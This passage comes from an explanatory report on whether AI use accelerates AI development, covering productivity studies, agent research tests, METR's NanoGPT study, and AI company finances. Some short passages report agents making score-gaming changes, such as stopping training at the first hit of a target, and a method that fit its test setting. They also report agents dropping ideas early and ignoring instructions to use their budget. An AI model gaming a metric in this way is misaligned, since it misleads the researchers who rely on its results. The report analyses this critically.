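That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. All three estimates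 are positive, but they vary widely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first started using AI, then grew to about 1.5 times the earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. This may partly explain why short trials find small effects. But better models also came out during those months. To separate their effect from that of longer use, the researchers looked for jumps in output after each model release, but an invented release in August 2025, when no model came out, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

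Knowing which explanation is right would help predict how soon a new model speeds up the work. If better models cause most of the gain, each new model can help as soon as staff have access to it. If people need months of practice, much of the benefit may arrive after the next model is out.

When managers set a target for pull requests, engineers can also meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure the value of the extra code.

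The company had trouble keeping up with review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal code that works but will be hard to maintain later.

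So the company avoided losing most of its extra output at the review stage, though partly by giving up human review. A frontier developer could do the same, but a subtle error in training code could produce a misleading experimental result without crashing anything, and that might waste far more time than a review would have taken.

It is unclear whether a frontier developer would gain more or less than this company did. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry because the company had no spending limits and many new codebases. The gain was 44 percent in newer codebases, compared with about 12 percent in those from before 2022, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the company uses much less AI than frontier developers do. Its spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, while OpenAI reported that its median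 researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day in August.

### From code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, through to releases, the finished versions made available to users. It compared changes in output between developers who adopted AI tools and similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

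These gains shrank at each later stage. The table also includes figures about the paper, taken from LeadDev's trade press article *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026).

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741 percent |
| Commits | 180 percent |
| Pull requests | 65 percent |
| Releases | 20 percent |
| Total use of apps | No increase found |

The September 2026 MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* puts the rise in releases at 30 percent. Either figure is a small fraction of the rise in commits. The last row of the table comes from four large app marketplaces, where Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

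An increase of 741 percent means 8.4 times as many lines of code, close to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. In the GitHub data, that increase came with only 20 to 30 percent more releases. Anthropic may well get more from its extra code, since a script for a single experiment can be useful without being released. But the comparison makes it hard to treat the eightfold figure as evidence of a research gain close to that size.

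Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to the human steps in the chain, a "weak link" that holds back the automated steps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, if AI effort became 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 percent.

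A standard formula shows what this implies. If *a* is AI effort and *h* is human effort, both start at 1, and both matter equally at first, then an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI effort increases tenfold and human effort stays the same, output rises by 26 percent, and further increases in AI effort add almost nothing. Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 in this formula, would give 82 percent because it assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining steps. The equal starting weights are an assumption for this example, and the elasticity for AI research could be quite different.

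Release counts are also an imperfect measure, and could understate the gain if a team puts more features into each release instead of releasing more often. Totals for the whole of GitHub can overstate it, because more accounts don't necessarily mean more usable software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in a single quarter, against a quarterly average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024.

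Older data suggest a similar gap between use and output. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python code and applied it to over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent.

The two larger field studies suggest that AI increases the amount of code people produce and merge. The 65 percent rise in pull requests on GitHub is fairly close to the 1.46-fold rise that He and colleagues attribute to AI. But much of the increase disappears before it reaches users. In AI research, the end product is a training method that works in a large model, and neither study followed any code that far.

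### Anthropic's tests of Claude as a researcher

Studies of people working with AI can't show what agents could do if nobody had to direct or check them. Anthropic and others have tested this by giving agents whole research tasks.

Anthropic repeats one such test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing a fixed set of tests for correct results. It can revise, run and time the code repeatedly. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

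The result is strong evidence of progress on this kind of task, because the code and checks stayed the same. But Anthropic warns against treating the 52x figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that nobody has tried to optimise may contain several easy 2x gains, and five of these would multiply to 32x, but the training code for a frontier model probably contains far fewer.

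A more ambitious test concerned an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with agents working in parallel. Anthropic scored them by the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

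The agents had far more working time than the researchers, ten times as much if each researcher worked 40 hours. A company may not care, since $18,000 is cheap for a result that people might have needed months to reach. A bigger problem is that the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It may have relied on features of the test setting, a common risk when a researcher, human or AI, can try many ideas against the same score. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

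The third test measured judgement during research sessions. Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from early 2026 where its researchers had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

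Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. With win rates of 64 percent in the first set and 20 percent in the second, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose poorly more than two-thirds of the time.

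The judge also had information about how the researcher's choice turned out, but not about how Claude's would have. That probably helped Claude in the first set, where the researcher's step had visibly failed, and hurt it in the second. The test's design is less likely to explain the increase from 51 to 64 percent, because both models were tested on the same moments. Claude might already be useful for a second opinion when a session seems to be going badly, if the researcher can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

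### Agents and people on the same budget

Anthropic's training-code test does not show what happens once the easy improvements are gone. METR (2026) studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, volunteers have set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest has some relevance for frontier models, because one contributor invented the Muon optimizer for it, a method for adjusting a model's numbers during training that other developers now use widely. METR had also said that such contests are worth studying because they allow it to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

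METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget for labour and experimental compute at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 is a better choice than a person if the budget is $1,000, but not if it is $10,000.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1 percent. An AI model also estimated the hours for all the records, and after METR adjusted those estimates using the interviews, they came to about 16 hours per 1 percent. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1 percent.

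METR then had six AI models each try to improve on record 78, from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement, because their apparent gains during the run were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, for expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have cut training time by 4 percent.

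The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He praised one GPT-5.5 change to how the program loads its data, and described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as stopping the training as soon as it first reached the target.

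METR compares research to picking apples to explain why running an agent ten times would not gain 10 percent, even if the agent can gain 1 percent for little money. An agent that reaches only the low branches picks them quickly, but going around the tree again doesn't help it reach the higher ones. People climb more slowly and keep finding apples. On this view, spending more on the same agents soon stops helping, but a better model helps because it can reach higher branches.

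The dollar figures are very rough. If 1 percent cost a person only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, which would make the agents look worse than they are. It left out the compute contributors paid for and much of the time spent on the published research and conversations that inspired them. The agents also started from code that other agents had helped improve. METR thinks the setup it gave them was inefficient, but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the maximum speedup.

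However, developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More importantly for AI companies, METR measured agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. METR expects a person who uses agents well to do better than either would alone, but it has not measured how much better.

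Anthropic's test produced a result of 52x, compared with 1.5 percent for NanoGPT. In both tests, agents tried to speed up the training of a small model, and the scores were clear. The models were different, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The main reason is probably that people had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours optimising NanoGPT.

### Research questions without a score

An agent can use a score to check whether it is making progress. Many research questions have no score, and someone has to decide what evidence would answer them. Researchers have sometimes tested agents on such questions by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. But peer review is inconsistent. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report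 only the ones that are accepted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

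Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional credit for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer said the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. The authors did find some minor results interesting and noted that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this before the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

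The logs show that the agents went wrong by dropping their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see how much was left and had been told to use it.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. An AI reviewer in the setup never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than doing it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. This is uncertain, because a reviewer that rejects every paper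 would also have been right about these two.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the weaknesses seem too severe for such bias to explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to Claude or its software.

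It is less clear what the results mean for newer models. The standard was also high, and an agent that can't write a NeurIPS paper alone could still save a researcher weeks by doing the engineering, as long as the researcher notices when it has given up on a good idea too early.

### Which parts of research the tests cover

Agents did best when someone else had set the goal and they could check their progress quickly and easily. This was true of Anthropic's training-code test and its research on weak supervisors. Anthropic describes the supervision project as open-ended because the agents designed every experiment, but Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a verifiable task because an automatic score determined which results were better. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the agents had a lot of freedom in how to solve the problem but could not choose what counted as a solution.

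A fixed goal and a quick way to check results are not enough for large gains, though. The NanoGPT task has both, and the agents still added little to what people had already achieved.

The tests barely measure how well agents choose problems, because humans picked the question every time. Agents were relatively weak at judging results in both Anthropic's next-step test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues. None of the studies covers large training runs. METR notes that finding out whether a new pre-training method works in a frontier model can take millions of dollars of compute. An agent can't try hundreds of variants at that price, so it has to predict which small-scale results will hold up in a bigger model. Such predictions can fail, as with the supervision method that did not transfer cleanly.

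How much these gaps matter depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, made by scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. If that is right, agents could speed up development a lot without choosing important problems. Kirgis and colleagues say it isn't known how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than improving a well-defined score.

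Even if Anthropic is right, the gains would depend on how much people have already optimised the work. Highly paid engineers have spent years improving the core training code of frontier models, so it probably resembles record 78 of the NanoGPT contest more than the starting code in Anthropic's test. But developers also write a great deal of new code for data, experiments and practice environments, which nobody has had time to improve. Agents are likely to find much larger gains there, and the value of those gains to AI development depends on how often that code delays the next model.

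## How other companies' use of AI pays for and feeds new models

A bank that uses Claude to rewrite its old software helps pay for AI research, even though it does none itself. Its payments add to Anthropic's revenue, and growing revenue makes investors more willing to fund the company. Anthropic spends the money on compute and staff, and uses some of each for research. The evidence for each of these links improved in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares on the stock market.

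### Customers pay whether or not they profit

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Most of it comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. By the end of that quarter, 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months.

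OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two totals aren't fully comparable. When a cloud company resells its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's figures are also more reliable because they come from a filing with the US securities regulator, although nobody has audited the 2026 results yet. OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors.

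News reports often quote a run rate instead, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is far above the revenue it has earned so far. Anthropic, for example, earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

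None of these figures show that the customers became more productive. McKinsey found in August 2026 that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their profits had stayed at 37 percent, even as developers' revenue rose sharply. If the bank pays $1 million for coding agents, Anthropic receives that money whether or not the bank's programmers finish more work.

The bank's results affect whether it pays again. In September, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. They presumably expect some benefit, but they may also be experimenting or trying to keep up with competitors. Customers who pay by use can cut back quickly if they are disappointed.

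### How much comes from revenue and how much from investors

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent far more than they earned, and investors have paid the difference. The table compares revenue with operating costs, which exclude changes in the value of financial instruments. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from audited accounts reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) gives the breakdown for 2025. The other cost figures are revenue plus the reported operating loss.

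| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $12.5 billion | 30 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38 percent |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48 percent |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 11 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36 percent |
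| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96 percent |

Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's current operations, including its research. Anthropic reported a $104 billion net loss for the same nine months, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, not money it spent, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Some investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

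OpenAI still depends on investors to cover about half its costs. It is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

Even Anthropic needs investors to pay for its growth. Before its share sale in November, it expected to raise $84.6 billion from the public and business partners, about two and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It already had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors are paying for expected use of AI, which may be much larger or smaller than current use.

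Lenders have also committed money ahead of revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to this plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of that debt is for chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic installs more of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without this promise, betting on Anthropic's future customers. They charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent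 on most of the protected debt.

Cloud suppliers also invest directly in AI developers, which makes it harder to treat investment as an independent judgement about demand. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over about ten years. Amazon can expect to get much of its investment back as payment for computing.

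### From money to chips

AI developers rent much of their compute from companies that build data centres, so customers' payments to developers reach the builders through long contracts. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI in 2026 at nearly $700 billion. This is a poor measure of spending on AI research because some of the money goes to power contracts and capacity for later years and, as Epoch AI notes, the leading AI developers don't use much of the world's AI compute.

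The developers' own capacity is more relevant. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power use, about 17-fold over the two years, because chips also improved.

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. Revenue at October's run rate would cover that but leave only about $10 billion for everything else, including salaries and payments to sales partners. Many of the later payments are due regardless of customer demand. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual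 revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

### How much of the compute goes to research

Compute bought with customers' money speeds up AI development only if some of it goes to research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so about 74 percent of the total went to research and training.

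That estimate relies on documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed research compute as a $1 billion charge, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the charge. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 show $7.8 billion in research and development costs and $2.65 billion in cost of revenue, which includes serving customers. These categories are broader than compute, but they also suggest that most of the money went to research.

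Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, which implies that research compute grew to about 2.7 times its 2024 level. This calculation is rough because it applies shares of a year's spending to the chips OpenAI had at the end of each year, but research compute almost certainly grew.

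Anthropic, by contrast, spent a smaller share of its compute budget on serving paying customers, down from 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Its total compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year before. Internal use includes any work Anthropic's staff do with Claude, so not all of this spending is on AI research.

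According to these accounts, of every $100,000 that customers paid Anthropic in the first half of 2026, about $15,000 covered the cost of serving them and about $19,000 went to partner fees and marketing. That left about $66,000. For every $100,000 of revenue, Anthropic also spent at least $36,000 on compute for training, research and internal use. The average customer therefore paid more for future models and Anthropic's own use of Claude than for the computing behind the service they received.

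This is recent, and it isn't true of every developer. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and had revenue of $27 million, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Even if Z.ai had spent all its revenue on that compute, investors would have had to pay most of the bill.

### What developers learn from customers

Customers can also supply information that helps improve a model. A developer's contract with a business customer determines whether it may train on that customer's files and conversations. But a developer can learn from how customers use its model without training on their text. For example, if coding agents at hundreds of companies keep failing on projects whose tests take over an hour to run, the developer could notice that customers abandon these sessions and build its own practice tasks with slow tests. Usage totals, error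 rates and complaints may be enough to show which weakness to work on.

Revenue can also buy data. Cunningham and colleagues include data collection, along with compute, among the things a growing economy can finance. This could matter if good training data became scarce.

Customers may resist sharing more data. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention for Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons Anthropic struggled against competitors in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that keeps more customer data might therefore learn more from each customer but have fewer customers.

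In the clearest documented case of AI use producing training data, the data went to a competitor. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) considers whether companies that learn from the leaders in this way can skip some expensive experiments. MiniMax spent about 23 percent of its research compute on final training runs, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI, as expected if it skipped some experiments. But Z.ai, which also trails the leaders, spent only 12 percent, so the evidence is inconclusive. Distillation mostly helps companies that are behind to catch up, and does much less to advance the most capable models.

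### When customers and researchers need the same chips

Selling AI can also slow research down. A chip that is serving customers can't run an experiment at the same time, and an engineer who keeps a product online has less time for the next model. Anthropic says it has consistently had more customer demand than compute, and that all its work draws on one pool of chips. It doesn't disclose how it divides them.

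Anthropic seems to have protected its research from this pressure fairly well. In the first half of 2026, it could have sold more computing to customers and still kept at least two-thirds for training, research and internal use. When demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved, it rents more at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on this short-term compute, which costs significantly more than chips under long contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme. The extra demand may have reduced Anthropic's profits more than its research, though some researchers may have waited longer for chips.

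OpenAI's shift from using about 74 percent of its compute for research in 2024 to an even split may reflect the same pressure. Its research compute still grew, but it would have grown faster if OpenAI had kept the 2024 split and bought the same number of chips. It probably couldn't have afforded that many chips with that split, because serving customers with the other half of its compute brought in revenue and helped persuade investors.

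SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is a more striking case. Its parent company, SpaceX, has begun renting some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract could be worth up to $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI can't train its own models on chips that its competitors are renting, but Anthropic can use them for research, so the rentals needn't slow AI development as a whole.

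### How long the route takes

A jump in business demand hurts research at first, because customers and researchers compete for the chips a developer already has. The benefits take longer because Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. The chips in the $34.5 billion deal are arriving in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and researchers then have to use them to develop and train a model. Unless a developer rents chips short-term, a rise in business use probably takes one to two years to lead to better models, whereas a coding agent that fixes a failed experiment can help the same day.

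Lending based on expected revenue can shorten this delay. In Epoch AI's case study, lenders paid for chips before the revenue arrived, so some of the research that future customers will pay for has already begun. But relying on lenders also makes research easier to disrupt. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might delay or reduce promised capacity if they lost it. If disappointing sales made lenders pull back, research could slow even at a developer with plenty of cash.

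There is strong evidence that business use now pays for a large amount of research compute at Anthropic, and that this gain outweighs the loss of chips to serving customers. The net effect is probably positive at OpenAI too, but investors still pay for so much that it is harder to tell what current customers add. It is much less certain how much sooner better models arrive as a result. Investors might have funded some of the same research without today's revenue, and nobody has measured how much slower progress would have been if fewer companies had bought AI.

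## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether internal use is the cause

If companies' use of AI speeds up AI development, better models should arrive sooner than they otherwise would. AI capability has risen faster since 2024, but that acceleration began before coding agents could have contributed much. A later acceleration would fit the spread of coding agents better, but most of the evidence for it comes from one company, Anthropic.

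### What the capability trends show

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent. The earlier rate is less reliable because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year.

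The ECI combines tests of very different difficulty by giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. In a simplified version, the model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. It scores 73 percent if its capability is one point higher and 98 percent if it is four points higher. A fifth point of capability raises the score by only about one percentage point, which a few faulty questions could obscure. When the best models score near the maximum on most tests, their ECI scores therefore depend on the few tests that are still hard, and a change in the pace of progress becomes difficult to detect.

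Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The increase works out to about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend. But Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that uncertainty alone means the rate could be anywhere from 11 to 20 points a year. The scores of publicly released models show no clear second acceleration, but a modest one is still possible.

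Another problem is that equal gains in ECI points may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. So if the ECI starts rising twice as many points per year, the improvement that researchers or customers notice may not double.

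METR's time horizons use units that are easier to understand. METR originally estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It suspected that the pace had increased in 2024 but had only six data points. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that the revised data showed much faster growth since 2024, at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the doubling time at roughly three months.

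METR's time horizon estimates reached about 17 hours in April 2026, but METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable, as Globaia notes. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If a model still succeeds at 70 percent of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that even after the January update, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. So time horizons became hard to measure in 2026, just as developers began to use agents heavily.

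### Coding agents came too late to explain 2024

The ECI began rising faster ten months before the February 2025 preview of Claude Code, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI estimates that time horizons also began to grow faster before the preview, in October 2024. Internal use could not have caused either change unless the much weaker tools of the time helped far more than anyone has reported.

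The gap may be even longer. Popst, a commenter on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, doubts that AI sped up any researcher at an AI developer before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025. Popst relies on anecdotes, but if this is right, AI started speeding up researchers at least a year and a half after progress accelerated.

Reasoning models are a better explanation. They work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, or trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI compares the gain of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

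However, the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of April, so they don't fit the timing perfectly either. The estimate may be a little early. Epoch AI's method looks for a single point at which progress sped up, and Epoch AI warns that real accelerations may be more gradual. A large jump in September could also pull the estimate towards an earlier month. Neither effect would move the date far enough for coding agents to be the cause.

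Popst suggests that the acceleration could be temporary, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, an expensive method that had started very small. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a model's training compute, making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it takes half of the compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A developer could therefore make several years' worth of gains in quick succession while they require little extra compute, and then slow down, whether or not agents write its code.

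More compute and staff could also have contributed. Both grew quickly at the leading developers, but steady growth in compute would mostly support steady progress. Compute could explain an acceleration only if it started growing faster or if developers started using it better, which reinforcement learning allowed them to do.

### Steady progress could still depend on AI

Internal use may have had an effect even though progress has followed a straight line since 2024. Progress might have slowed without it, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before.

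For example, suppose that without AI, progress would have fallen from 15 points a year to 12 and then to 10. If AI made research 1.25 times as fast in the second year and 1.5 times as fast in the third, the index would still rise by 15 points every year. AI's effect would not be visible in the index alone, even though AI would be responsible for a third of the progress in the third year.

This makes any effect of AI hard to detect in the trend, but it isn't evidence that AI had an effect. Growth in compute or in the number of researchers could have offset the same slowdown. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on both the inputs to research and its results.

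The most useful evidence would be a developer's yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, alongside its headcount and experimental compute. If the gains held steady while staff and compute barely grew, AI would be a likely reason. If staff and compute had both tripled, much less of the gains could be due to AI. A developer could also give its best internal model to some research teams a few months before others and compare how quickly their methods improved. Even a temporary loss of access would provide useful evidence, provided researchers kept their compute.

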